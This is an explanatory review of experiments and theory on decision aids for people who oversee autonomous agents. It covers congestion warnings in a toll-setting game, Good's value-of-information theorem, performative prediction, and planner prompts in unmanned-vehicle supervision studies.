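The lack of change in the other three conditions is also weak evidence. With 12 people in each group, a test would miss a true effect of half a standard deviation about four times out of five, so the warnings could have been moderately helpful or harmful in any of these conditions. Shen and colleagues also did not test whether the effect in the harmed condition differed significantly from those in the others. The study therefore does not show that warnings are harmless when agents are adaptive or power is unlimited.

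### What the experiment did not test

The experiment tested only one kind of decision support. The system showed colours and never recommended a toll, so the results don't show whether people would follow good recommendations, reject bad ones, or anchor on a proposed toll. Other aids might do better or worse for reasons that didn't apply here.

Shen and colleagues also did not vary the accuracy of the warnings. Everyone saw forecasts that were correct about 80% of the time, so it is unknown whether a perfect forecast would have prevented the loss of traffic. If their explanation is correct, it might not have, because marking a road red does not tell regulators how to fix the problem, even when the warning is accurate.

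The participants were again novices who played a single game. An experienced regulator might see a red road and immediately know which toll to change. But someone who has worked with warnings from the first day might never learn how the cars behave. The experiment tested neither possibility, because nobody played a second game and nobody who had learned with warnings later had to manage without them.

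Shen and colleagues conclude that decision support should help regulators either form an accurate mental model of the agents or divide their time between studying the agents and intervening. They did not build or test either kind of aid. The failure of one warning system is a reason to try these alternatives, but it doesn't show that they would work.

### No replication, and one related experiment

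Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment since 2017. In the closest recent study, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), the drivers themselves received a congestion warning, and no regulator set tolls.

In the main part of Ezaki and colleagues' study, 50 agents, each run by the same GPT language model, chose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. A trip took 20 minutes plus up to 80 more, in proportion to the share of agents on the road, so an even split gave everybody a 60-minute trip. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers were expected to switch to that road and that it might become congested. The average rose to 95 minutes because about 96% of the agents took the other road.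 With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but few did.

This comparison is much cleaner than the one in the toll experiment. Ezaki and colleagues ran ten pairs of simulations, with and without the warning, and trips were longer with the warning in every pair. But the result depended on who was driving, as groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split.

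The study doesn't confirm or refute the result for regulators, because its warning did harm by changing the drivers' own choices, whereas the cars in the toll experiment never received the forecast. The study is more relevant to a city deciding whether to send its congestion forecasts to the cars as well as to its own officials. The number of cars that receive the forecast could also matter. Among the mixtures that Ezaki and colleagues tried with 50 agents, trips were shortest when 12 agents received the tip and warning and the other 38 received only the previous day's travel times.

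## Why can an accurate forecast make the whole system do worse?

A wrong forecast can mislead a regulator, but it is less obvious how an accurate one could do harm, since the regulator can always ignore it. The statistician I. J. Good formalized this reasoning in 1967, proving that an ideal decision-maker who acts alone never expects to do worse by looking at free information before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, credits a 1931 article by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey as forerunners.

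The theorem is correct, but a person setting tolls for other people's cars can violate its assumptions in several ways.

### Why free information should help

Suppose there is a football match on half of all evenings. Raising the toll on the stadium road saves the average driver 10 minutes on match nights but adds 4 minutes to the average driver's trip on other nights. An official who cannot tell whether there is a match does best by always raising the toll, which saves 3 minutes on average. If the official gets a forecast that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of evening, and raises the toll only when it predicts a match, the average saving rises to 3.6 minutes. A perfect forecast would raise the saving to 5 minutes, while a worthless one would leave it at 3 because the official would ignore it.

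In general, let p stand for what the forecast might show, Pr(p) for its probability, and U(a, p) for the expected benefit of action a in that case. Then

value without the forecast = max over a of Σ Pr(p) × U(a, p)

value with the forecast = Σ Pr(p) × (max over a of U(a, p))

Without the forecast, the official has to choose one action for all cases. The forecast lets the official choose the best action for each case, which is at least as good in that case as any single action. The official therefore can't do worse with the forecast than without it.

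Ahmed and Salow set out the proof's assumptions in *Don't Look Now*. Looking must take no money, time or other resources, and must not cause the decision-maker to miss any opportunities. It must not affect any event that the success of the available actions depends on. The decision-maker must also revise beliefs by the rules of probability and then choose the action with the highest expected benefit.

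They argue that the theorem can fail even for someone this rational. Suppose a clock hand can point in any of 60 directions, and a glance narrows its position to three neighbouring ones, with the true position in the middle. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the observer pays 60 cents for a bet that wins $1 on an even number, and loses. The same happens at every position, so the observer would have done better not to look. The example works only if people can fail to know exactly what their own evidence is, which philosophers dispute. A forecast could harm a regulator in more ordinary ways.

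### Watching the warnings instead of the cars

Even a free warning takes attention. According to Wheeler, defenders of Good's principle traditionally argue that apparent exceptions always involve a hidden cost of learning. Limited attention fits this description well, because a regulator who watches a warning screen has less time to learn how the agents respond to tolls.

Even perfect warnings can do more harm than good if an official relies on them instead of studying the cars. Suppose an official who has studied the cars picks a toll that works 75% of the time, while one who hasn't succeeds 25% of the time. Without warnings, an official notices 60% of jams early enough to act, so one who has studied the cars relieves 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% of all jams. With warnings, an official notices every jam in time, but one who hasn't studied the cars relieves only 25%. Better forecasts cannot close this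 gap, because the official already knows about every jam but usually picks a toll that doesn't work.

An ideal decision-maker would avoid the problem by looking at the forecast only when that was more useful than watching the cars, so the harm also requires a mistake about where to look. That mistake would be easy to make in the toll game because the warnings coloured the roads on the same map that showed the cars, and a red road is hard to ignore. A participant who played only once also had no chance to learn how much the colours were hurting performance.

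### Acting again before the last change has worked

Suppose a road has 20 cars too many, and each toll increase removes 10 of them after two periods. The table shows three regulators. The first raises the toll whenever the road is over capacity, the second waits two periods after every increase, and the third uses a two-period forecast that includes the increases already made.

| Period | Acts whenever the road is over capacity | Waits two periods after each increase | Uses the forecast |
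|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 over, acts | 20 over, acts | 20 over, forecast 20 over, acts |
| 1 | 20 over, acts | 20 over, waits | 20 over, forecast 10 over, acts |
| 2 | 10 over, acts | 10 over, acts | 10 over, forecast 0 over, stops |
| 3 | 0 over, stops | 10 over, waits | 0 over |
| 4 | 10 below capacity | 0 over | 0 over |

The regulator who acts whenever the road is over capacity makes three increases when two would do, and overshoots by 10 cars. Waiting avoids this but adds one period of congestion. Using the forecast works best because it shows in period 2 that the earlier increases will be enough.

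A forecast that left out the earlier increases would not help here. In period 2 it would still show 10 cars too many, and the regulator would make the unnecessary third increase. It could leave a regulator who would otherwise have waited worse off, because each new warning looks like a reason to act again.

Even a forecast that includes every earlier increase can cover too few periods. Suppose each increase takes three periods to work, and the forecast covers only the next period. The regulator sees that the road will be 20 over capacity in period 1, 20 over in period 2 and 10 over in period 3, and orders another increase each time. By period 5 the road is again 10 below capacity, although every forecast was right.

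In this example the regulator looks at free information but doesn't choose the best action given everything they know, including their own recent toll changes. The damage depends on where the extra cars go. In the toll game, a road loses much less traffic when it has slightly too few cars than when it has slightly too many, so an overshoot of 10 might do little harm on the road itself. But those 10 cars go elsewhere and could jam a road that had been flowing well.

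### People forget what they have already set in motion

This mistake is very common in the laboratory. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) studied it with the Beer Distribution Game, a teaching exercise developed at MIT. Four players run a supply chain as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and order more beer from the next player up the chain (the factory brews its own), but the beer takes weeks to arrive. Every case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and every case a player owes but cannot deliver costs $1. The players try to minimise the team's total costs but may not discuss their plans. Customer demand changes only once, rising from 4 cases a week to 8 in week 5.

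Sterman collected 48 games with 192 players and analysed the 11 games with reliable records. The average team's costs were ten times higher than those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. The swings in orders grew along the chain towards the factory. Factory orders peaked at 32 cases a week on average, although customers never bought more than 8.

To find out why, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders:

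order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer already on order)

Here α is the share of any shortage the player tries to make up each week, and β is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. A player with β = 0 forgets an order until the beer arrives. Sterman compares this player to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter walks past because the first has not come yet.

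The rule explained 71% of the variation in orders on average, and the average β was only 0.34. One factory manager had a β of 0 and an α of 0.65, and so ordered about two-thirds of the missing beer each week for three weeks before any of it arrived. The manager's orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock.

Most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, they typically drew a large rise followed by a collapse, and many said better demand forecasts would have helped. He agrees that they probably would, but points out that even a perfect forecast would not stop a manager who ignores pending orders from ordering too much. Croson and Donohue (2006) support him in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*. They told every player how likely each level of demand was and removed the usual operational causes of the swings, but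 the swings persisted.

People also mismanage resources they don't share. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, Moxnes asked 83 people, most from the Norwegian fisheries sector, to each manage a simulated fish stock with no competitors. On average, they built 60% too much fishing capacity and reduced the stock to 15% below its best level. Moxnes thinks the likely explanation is that they misjudged feedback.

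Practice may help. Fu and Gonzalez found that beer game players improved significantly with repeated play, contrary to the view that people cannot learn to handle such systems.

Sterman and Moxnes both measured results for a whole system (a team's costs, a fish stock), not just the quality of single decisions. But neither compared people with and without an aid, and their players controlled orders or boats directly. The experiments make it plausible that toll-setters forget their own recent changes, but they don't show whether a warning makes them forget more.

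### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also become inaccurate because people act on it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible, since any influential forecast would change the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of later work on this problem, gives traffic as an example. If a service predicts that a route will be quiet, drivers switch to it and it fills up.

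Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if decisions based on it influence the outcome. An ordinary forecaster looks for the model θ with the smallest average error on a fixed set of data. If predictions are performative, each model produces its own data, D(θ), and the quantity to minimise is the performative risk:

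PR(θ) = average error of θ on data drawn from D(θ)

When a model becomes inaccurate, developers often retrain it on the latest data, but that data reflects how people responded to the previous model. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that results from using it, so retraining would leave it unchanged.

For example, suppose that every evening 90 cars head for a bridge with room for 60. The official uses tolls to divert one car for every two forecast above 60. If the forecast is 90, the official diverts 15 cars and only 75 arrive. The forecaster sees this and predicts 75 the next evening. The official then diverts fewer cars, and about 83 arrive. The next forecasts are 83 and 79, and they eventually settle at 80, where the official diverts 10 cars and exactly 80 arrive.

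The final forecast is accurate, but it produces worse traffic than the wrong forecast did, with 80 cars on the bridge instead of 75. An official who understood the situation would divert 30 cars every evening whatever the forecast, so the harm depends on the official responding to the forecast by a fixed rule of thumb.

Retraining doesn't always settle on one forecast. Suppose the official diverts two cars for every car forecast above 60. A forecast of 90 then leaves only 30 cars on the bridge. After retraining, the forecast is 30, so the official diverts none and 90 cars arrive. The forecasts alternate between 90 and 30 indefinitely. A forecast of 70 would come true, but retraining never reaches it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if outcomes respond weakly enough to the model and the error measure is smooth and strongly convex. In the bridge example, it converges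 if raising the forecast by one car changes the number that arrive by less than one.

As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, economists showed in the 1950s that at least one forecast will still come true after it is published, if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. But an official who acts only when the predicted chance of a jam exceeds one half creates such a jump. The official then prevents the jam if the prediction is above one half and lets it happen if the prediction is below.

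These results also make a forecaster's track record hard to interpret. A warning that leads the official to prevent a jam looks like a false alarm afterwards. A good record can be misleading too. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so that jams follow 70% of the time when it gives them a 70% chance. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) states that a predictor can be calibrated to the outcomes it causes and still have the highest possible performative risk, meaning its expected error on those outcomes. Suppose a published 50% chance of a jam makes drivers behave so erratically that jams happen half the time, while a published chance of zero leads to no jams. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the first doesn't help anyone tell which days will have jams.

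Robert Lucas made a related argument about economic policy in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. Economists were using patterns in past data, such as the relation between inflation and unemployment, to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that people's behaviour depends partly on the policies they expect, so a new policy can change the patterns used to predict its effects. It is safer for economists to model what people want and know, and derive from that how they would behave under the new policy.

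The same applies to tolls. If 90% of the cars at a junction take a certain road when the toll is 50 cents, that percentage may change when the toll rises to 70 cents. To predict the new percentage, a forecaster must know how much the cars value the trip. Good's theorem doesn't cover a regulator who overlooks this. In his proof, the decision-maker learns about events that don't depend on the action chosen, but tomorrow's traffic jam depends on what the regulator does today.

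### When agents learn how the regulator responds

Good's decision-maker also acts alone. If other players can learn how a better-informed regulator will behave, they may change their own behaviour, and everyone can end up worse off.

A simple version of a standard game theory example shows why. A fleet owner decides whether to serve a district across a river. Each day the cars need one of two bridges, with equal probability. The city can set a moderate toll on both bridges or a high toll on one of them, and its official wants revenue for repairs. If the owner stays away, the owner gets 1 and the city gets 0. If the owner serves the district, the payoffs are as follows.

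| Tolls | Owner | City |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate on both bridges | 2 | 2 |
| High on the bridge the cars need | 0 | 3 |
| High on the other bridge | 3 | 0 |

Without a forecast, a high toll on one bridge earns the city 1.5 on average and the moderate toll earns 2, so the official chooses the moderate toll. The owner serves the district, and each side gets 2.

Now the official gets a perfect forecast of which bridge the cars will need, and the owner knows the official has it. Once the cars are coming, a high toll on that bridge earns the city 3 instead of 2. The owner expects this and doesn't send them, so the owner gets 1 and the city gets 0. The official would gladly promise to ignore the forecast, but would have a reason to break that promise once the cars set out.

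The forecast does harm only if the agent or its owner learns. If simple cars never noticed the high tolls, they would keep coming, and the forecast would earn the city more money. The harm also requires a conflict of interest. An official who cared about the total would keep the moderate toll even with the forecast, because the moderate toll gives the two sides a combined 4 and the high toll gives them 3.

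Good's proof excludes such cases by assuming that looking has no effect on anything that matters to the choice. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a simple example of the problem. A reliable predictor puts $1 in a black box if she expects you to look out of the window before choosing a box, and $2 in a white box if she expects you not to. She leaves the other box empty. People who look tend to leave with $1 instead of $2, although the weather they see outside has nothing to do with the boxes.

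Information can also harm everyone if it arrives before they have agreed to share a risk, an effect that economists associate with *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971). Suppose one of two bridges will close for repairs, and each bridge carries a different owner's fleet. Before anyone knows which bridge will close, both owners would agree to split the loss. If the city announces the closure first, the owner whose bridge stays open has no reason to sign. Before the announcement, both owners would have preferred that the city wait until they had made the agreement.

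### Which explanations fit the warning system?

Strategic behaviour by the cars cannot explain the lower throughput in the toll game. The loss occurred with simple cars, which learned nothing. Even the adaptive cars learned only how long each road took and did not model the person setting the tolls. Strategic behaviour could matter a great deal with more sophisticated agents, but the 2017 experiment provides no evidence about it.

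Limited attention fits the evidence better, because few participants with warnings in the condition where throughput fell knew which junction the cars favoured. But Shen and colleagues did not record where people looked, so the questionnaire is only indirect evidence of attention.

The delay between a toll change and its effect on traffic may have contributed. Every car learned of a new toll immediately, but cars chose roads only at junctions, so a higher toll did not affect cars already on a crowded road. A participant who expected the road to clear immediately might have raised the toll again. But participants with unlimited power had the most freedom to do this, and the warnings barely changed their results. Perhaps they were already adjusting tolls so often that the colours made no difference, though this is only a guess.

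Shen and colleagues' description of the software suggests that the forecast may also have lagged behind the participants' toll changes. The software used the percentage of cars that chose each road at each junction. If it calculated those percentages from past choices, as seems likely, a new toll would have affected the forecast only after enough cars had reached a junction and responded. Lucas identified this weakness, although here the cars' decision rule stayed the same and only the choices it produced changed.

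In the earlier example, a road with room for 40 cars turns red because 15 cars will still be on it and 27 of the 30 at the junction are expected to join them. If the participant raises the toll enough that only 12 join, the road will hold 27 cars, too few even for a yellow warning. But if the software still predicts that 27 will join, the road stays red, and the participant may spend more of the budget on a problem they have already solved.

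This would fit the fall in throughput when the budget was limited, because a wasted toll change does more harm then. The forecasts could still have been 80% accurate overall if most of their errors came just after a toll change, when the participant was deciding whether to act again. Shen and colleagues do not say how far back the percentages went or whether the software adjusted them for new tolls. If the percentages were based mostly on the last few seconds, the lag would have been short. Anyone with the game logs could check by comparing the accuracy of the warnings just after a toll change with their accuracy at other times.

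## What happens when the system proposes a plan instead of a warning?

A proposed plan gives people a course of action that they can accept, change or reject, while a warning leaves them to work out what to do. Researchers have tested such plans with people who each supervise a small fleet of unmanned vehicles. The fleets did worse when the software prompted people too often, and people who ignored the prompts did worse than people who followed them. Another research group found that people with a planner spent less effort than people without one, but did not find more targets.

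The participants were supervisors, not regulators, and the experiments measured mission performance, such as how many targets the fleet found. Mission performance is a system-wide outcome, but each system had one owner and one set of goals, so the results provide little evidence about collective welfare when many owners compete for the same roads.

### How one person runs the fleet

The MIT experiments all used the same simulator. Cummings, How and colleagues describe it in detail in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. Each supervisor had a helicopter-like drone, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The mission was to find hidden, moving targets, keep track of them and destroy the hostile ones.

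The vehicles divided the work among themselves by auction. Each one bid the amount that a task would add to the value of its own plan, and the highest bidder took the task. If searching a bay would add 5 points to the boat's plan and 8 points to a drone's, the drone searched it. The network was decentralised, with no central computer assigning tasks, so the vehicles could swap tasks without waiting for the supervisor.

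The supervisor decided which tasks the fleet should do. This included adding searches in places that looked promising, classifying each target as hostile, friendly or unknown, and approving missile launches. The supervisor also had to answer messages from a command centre.

When the planner had a better schedule, a button turned green and a sound played. Pressing the button opened a screen that compared the proposed schedule with the current one. The supervisor could accept the proposal, ask for changes or keep the current schedule. The screen replaced the map, so the supervisor could not study a plan and watch the vehicles at the same time. If the supervisor ignored the prompt, the fleet carried on with the last approved plan.

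### Prompts that came too fast

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) varied how often the planner prompted people. Thirty-one people each ran three ten-minute missions, with prompts every 30 seconds in one, every 45 seconds in another and every 120 seconds in a third. The planner could typically find a better schedule every ten seconds, so the software held new schedules back until the next prompt was due.

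Rapid replanning raised people's workload, measured as the share of the mission they spent busy, and the fleet performed worse overall. Every prompt offered an improvement by the planner's own scoring, but people needed time to examine each proposal. If that took 10 seconds, the roughly 20 prompts in a ten-minute mission at the fastest rate would take up a third of the supervisor's time, while the 5 prompts at the slowest rate would take up about 8%. The extra 15 proposals would have to improve the schedule enough to make up for two and a half minutes away from the map.

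Here the experimenters controlled the demands on people's attention directly. The same people worked at all three rates, so differences between groups of people cannot explain the differences between rates, as they could in the experiment on congestion warnings.

### The people who ignored the planner

Only 9 of the 31 participants consistently looked at the proposed plans when the software prompted them. These nine had significantly better mission performance and a lower workload than the other 22, who ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time.

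They changed about 30% of the proposed plans before approving them. They stood out because they looked at plans when prompted, whether or not they ended up agreeing with them.

Participants weren't assigned to follow or ignore the planner, so its link with performance is only a correlation. The nine played more video games than average and had no military experience, while the participants with military experience tended to have negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles. Skilled gamers may be better at running a simulated fleet whether or not they use the planner. Poor performance could also lead people to ignore the planner, because someone who is falling behind has less time to answer prompts. To find out whether ignoring the planner lowers performance, an experimenter would have to tell a random half of the participants to look at every plan and let the rest choose when to look.

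Even if ignoring the prompts did cause the worse results, it could have done so in two ways. People who ignored the planner missed its proposals, but many also replanned on their own initiative. Cummings and colleagues conclude that operators who did both raised their own workload and kept the fleet from working at full capacity. The worse results may therefore have come from replanning too often, and only partly from missing good advice. People with unlimited power over tolls similarly adjusted them too often.

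It is also unclear how good the advice was. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, reports that about 35% of participants were frustrated by the planner. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". The planner scored schedules with a fixed formula that covered only what its designers had thought to include. A supervisor who gives one part of the map more weight than the formula does may be right to reject a higher-scoring schedule, so a count of ignored prompts cannot show whether supervisors relied on the planner too little or had good reason to disagree with it.

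### A default that stuck

If prompting people at the wrong rate does harm, one remedy is to let them choose the rate. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, added a dial that let operators set the time between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds or turn prompts off. Twenty-nine people each ran three 15-minute missions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They could change the interval at any time, and did so in 54 of the 87 missions.

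The starting interval influenced the final interval (p = 0.041). The final intervals in the table exclude the four missions that ended with prompts turned off.

| Starting interval | Supervisors who never changed it | Median final interval | Mean final interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 30 seconds | 71 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 45 seconds | 81 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 69 seconds | 94 seconds |

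This is the closest evidence on anchoring among people who supervise autonomous agents, although the anchor was an initial setting rather than advice. Starting the interval at 120 seconds instead of 30 made the mean final interval 22 seconds longer, so about a quarter of the original 90-second difference remained at the end of the mission. Using medians, about 43% remained.

Clare and colleagues find a more significant effect (p < 0.001) on the time-weighted average interval over the whole mission. But that average includes the time before anyone touched the dial. Suppose a supervisor prefers 60 seconds whatever the starting value, and turns the dial to 60 after three minutes. The average is 54 seconds if the mission starts at 30, and 72 seconds if it starts at 120. The final setting is a better measure because it is 60 seconds in both cases.

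Some of the effect on the final setting may be inertia. A supervisor who never touched the dial may have judged 30 seconds about right because it was the value displayed, which would be anchoring, or may have been too busy to think about the dial, which would be inertia. Requiring everyone to enter a value after a few minutes would help separate the two. The difference may not matter much to someone designing such a system, since a large share of users keep the default either way.

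The starting interval had less influence on when people replanned than on how they set the dial. People could open the planning screen at any time, and the average time between their actual replans did not differ significantly between the three starting intervals (p = 0.466). In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, an earlier conference paper on adjustable prompts, Maere and Clare (2010) concluded that operators favoured particular intervals regardless of where they started. The starting interval did change how much people differed from each other. After a 30-second start nearly everyone replanned rapidly, while after a 120-second start some replanned rapidly and others seldom.

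### Did the default affect the mission?

Missions that started with prompts every 30 seconds had the worst results for finding and tracking targets, and those that started with prompts every 45 seconds destroyed the most hostile targets (p < 0.001 for each measure). The area searched did not differ significantly. The effects on the other three measures were sizeable. When all 87 missions are ranked on each measure, the starting interval accounts for about 21% of the variation in rank for targets found and for tracking, and about 31% for hostile targets destroyed.

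The starting interval affected the mission a great deal but had no significant effect on how often people replanned, which is hard to explain. The average interval people chose also did not correlate significantly with any performance measure. Perhaps the early minutes matter most, and frequent prompts disrupted the first search before people had time to adjust the dial. A slightly harder scenario could also produce this pattern if each starting interval was always paired with the same scenario. Clare and colleagues used three scenarios, which they describe as different but similar in difficulty, and they do not say whether the pairing was fixed.

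The dial did help people avoid being overloaded by the planner. When the prompting rate was fixed, faster prompts had kept people busier, but with the dial, workload did not differ significantly between the three starting intervals. But Clare and colleagues write that the dial did not improve performance overall. Missions that began with rapid prompts still went worse than the others.

Maere and Clare also report that more replanning led the fleet to destroy more targets but track them less well. If so, the best replanning rate depends on how much the fleet's owner values each task, and no single default would suit every mission.

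### Adding a person to a planner

The most optimistic estimate from this research is that human guidance improved performance by up to 50%. Cummings and colleagues based it on the nine people in the 2010 experiment who had looked at plans when prompted. They compared these nine with one person who, in 27 missions, deliberately accepted every plan the planner proposed and never added a search.

The nine found over 20% more targets than the obedient operator at every prompting rate, and up to 50% more at the best rate. They also searched up to 30% more of the area when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, but not significantly more when prompts came every 120 seconds. Their guidance made no measurable difference to how well the fleet tracked targets or how many hostile targets it destroyed.

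This division of labour fits how the planner worked. Calculating a search path takes exponentially more time the further ahead the planner looks, so each vehicle planned only four waypoints ahead. A person looking at the whole map could see a distant, unsearched corner and send a vehicle there. Tracking requires rapid, precise calculation of where several targets and vehicles will be, which the planner does much faster than a person. The planner also kept track of targets between 79% and 99% of the time without help, which left little room for improvement.

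The 50% is a best case. The 22 participants who did not consistently follow the prompts performed worse, so the comparison left them out. A typical participant would presumably have improved on the planner by less, and some may have made the results worse. All the obedient missions also came from one person, although this matters less when the role calls for no decisions.

More importantly, the comparison measures the effect of adding a person to automation, not the effect of giving advice to a person. Suppose the planner finds 10 targets on its own and 15 with a person guiding it, a gain of 50%. If the same person could find 16 by scheduling the vehicles without any proposals, the planner's advice would be doing harm despite that gain. The MIT experiments cannot rule this out because they had no group that worked without the planner. Such harm seems unlikely in a task that requires so much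 calculation, but a study would have to measure it.

The obedient operator's missions also suggest that rapid replanning does some harm unrelated to human workload. This operator followed every proposal, usually within half a second, and had nothing to think about, but the fleet still searched less of the area when prompts came more often. Cummings and colleagues think this is because vehicles search in their spare time. Vehicles get new tracking tasks only when the supervisor approves a plan, so with fewer approvals they spend longer searching. This is tentative, because the effect of the interval between prompts was not statistically significant across the obedient operator and the nine supervisors together.

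### Letting people set the planner's goals

Participants had complained about the planner's priorities, so the MIT group also tried letting people change them. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues compared three versions of the planner. One had fixed goals, one let the supervisor pick a single goal at a time, and one let the supervisor pick any combination of goals, weighted equally.

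People rated their own performance and confidence highest when they could combine goals. They also had better situational awareness and more spare mental capacity. The fleet's performance did not differ significantly. Clare, whose thesis describes the 30-person experiment, adds that choosing one goal at a time improved results on particular goals, such as finding new targets, but also led to some breaches of the rules of engagement, including destroying a target without permission.

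An older experiment by Forest and colleagues, which Clare describes, also found that people did not perform best with the system they preferred. Six people planned drone missions before take-off and were told to hit valuable targets in little time. They gave the highest ratings to the screen that gave them the most control over the planner's goals, but by those two measures they made their best plans on a screen that gave them no such control. The sample was very small, and the participants may have been weighing risks that the scoring ignored. Still, a supervisor who feels more confident and better informed may not be running a better mission, and a study that measured only confidence and awareness would have made the adjustable planner look like a clear success.

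### Adding a planner to a person

*A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments* (Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues) makes the comparison that the MIT experiments lack. Forty people worked in pairs, using six simulated drones to search a disaster area for 20 hidden targets. One person in each pair planned the drones' routes and the other watched their cameras.

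Each pair ran four missions of up to ten minutes. In two, they assigned every drone by hand. In the other two, a planner proposed which drone should go where, either on request or after a drone had failed or finished a task. The pair could change any part of the proposal. If they sent a drone to a specific place, the planner kept that assignment and rearranged the others to fit. With each method, the pair ran one mission in which all the drones worked and then one in which three of the six failed at unexpected moments.

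The planner clearly reduced effort. When drones failed, people using it made 32 fewer mouse clicks on average, and they also clicked less when none failed. But pairs found about as many targets with the planner as without it (p = 0.642), and the number of targets found per task also did not differ significantly. These results are more modest than the lower workload and better replanning claimed in the paper's summary.

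In missions where drones failed, pairs completed an average of 5.9 tasks with the planner and 2.6 by hand. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), except for the simplest tasks, which only required a drone to reach a point on the map. The number of tasks completed with the planner varied widely between pairs (standard deviation 8.1), so a few pairs may account for much of the higher average.

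The planner slightly reduced workload when drones failed, but increased it by a larger amount when none did. On a standard questionnaire where higher scores mean a heavier load, the people planning the routes averaged 29.9 with the planner and 31.0 by hand when drones failed. When none failed, they averaged 35.2 with the planner and 28.9 by hand, perhaps because they felt they had to keep checking the planner. One participant described watching each new allocation "from the corner of my eye, just to make sure".

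With 20 pairs, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement in the number of targets found. Performance also fell over the four missions, probably through fatigue. Half the pairs began with the planner and half without it, so fatigue should not favour either method overall. But fatigue makes the effect of the failures hard to measure, because the mission with failures always came second.

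People accepted most of what the planner proposed. They assigned drones by hand about 5 times per mission with the planner and about 26 times without it. They also spent less time planning before launch. This might have left them with a poorer understanding of the mission, but the study did not test that. In interviews, participants described the planner's behavior reasonably well. They said it chose the shortest paths and did not account for which tasks mattered most to them. Some sent two drones to an important area so that if one failed, the planner would give its task to the other. These people had learned to predict the planner well enough to exploit it, and a regulator would need a similar mental model.

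### A plan also sets the pace

The main gap in the toll game's congestion warnings was that a red road did not show people which toll to change. A plan fills that gap, but people must then decide whether to use it. When plans arrive at set intervals, whoever chooses the interval also determines how often people consider intervening. The MIT experiments suggest that this can matter as much as what the plans contain, since supervisors did worse with rapid prompts even though each prompt offered a schedule that scored higher than the current one. The planner that Ramchurn and colleagues tested mostly let users and events determine the timing, but it still added to users' workload when no drones failed. Reducing interruptions may therefore be only part of making a planner easy to work with.

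The pace of proposals is likely to matter even more to a regulator. Once a supervisor approves a plan, the vehicles carry it out, and the planner can predict what they will do because they run its own auction. A program that recommends tolls can only estimate how other people's cars will respond, and the actual response takes time to appear. If the program proposed a new toll every 30 seconds, many proposals would come before traffic had fully responded to the last one, and an official who accepted them all would be adjusting tolls too often. Letting officials slow the proposals down might not be enough. When the supervisors at MIT started with prompts every 30 seconds, at least half of those who kept prompts on were still getting them that often when the mission ended.

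## When do overseers follow bad advice or reject good advice?

The fleet experiments couldn't show whether people were wrong to ignore the planner, because nobody knew the best plan. Experiments on AI-assisted judgement avoid this problem by using questions with known answers, such as whether a sentence is true. People in these experiments often followed wrong advice when they saw the software's verdict. Showing them only the evidence behind the verdict prevented this, but it also helped them less when the software was right. All of these experiments measured the quality of individual judgements rather than collective welfare.

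### How often must advice be right?

Suppose advice is right with probability q. It adds g percentage points to a person's accuracy on questions where it is right, and removes h points on questions where it is wrong. On average, the advice helps if

q × g > (1 − q) × h

which is the same as q > h / (g + h). If g is 10 points and h is 20, the advice must be right more than two-thirds of the time. Advice that is right 60% of the time would lower accuracy by 2 points, and advice that is right 80% of the time would raise it by 4.

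Both g and h depend on the person as well as the software. Both are zero for someone who ignores all advice. Someone who copies all advice is right exactly as often as the software, so the advice helps only if the software is more accurate than they would be without it.

Skill also matters. The same program could help a beginner and harm an expert, because right advice can only fix answers the person would have got wrong. An official who picks the right toll 60% of the time can gain at most 40 percentage points of accuracy from right advice and lose at most 60 from wrong advice. An official who is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points and lose at most 90.

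### Why better judgements may not improve the system

The break-even rule counts every mistake equally, but some wrong tolls delay drivers far more than others, as in Pigou's example. An aid could raise accuracy and still lengthen the average trip if it corrected an official's tolls on five quiet streets but led the official to set the wrong toll on one busy bridge.

A shared aid can also lead several people to make the same mistakes. If three officials vote on whether to close a lane, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If a program then raises each official's accuracy to 85%, but they all rely on it and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 85% of the time. The group's decisions get worse even though each official has become more accurate. An experiment that tested the officials one at a time would miss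 the group's decline.

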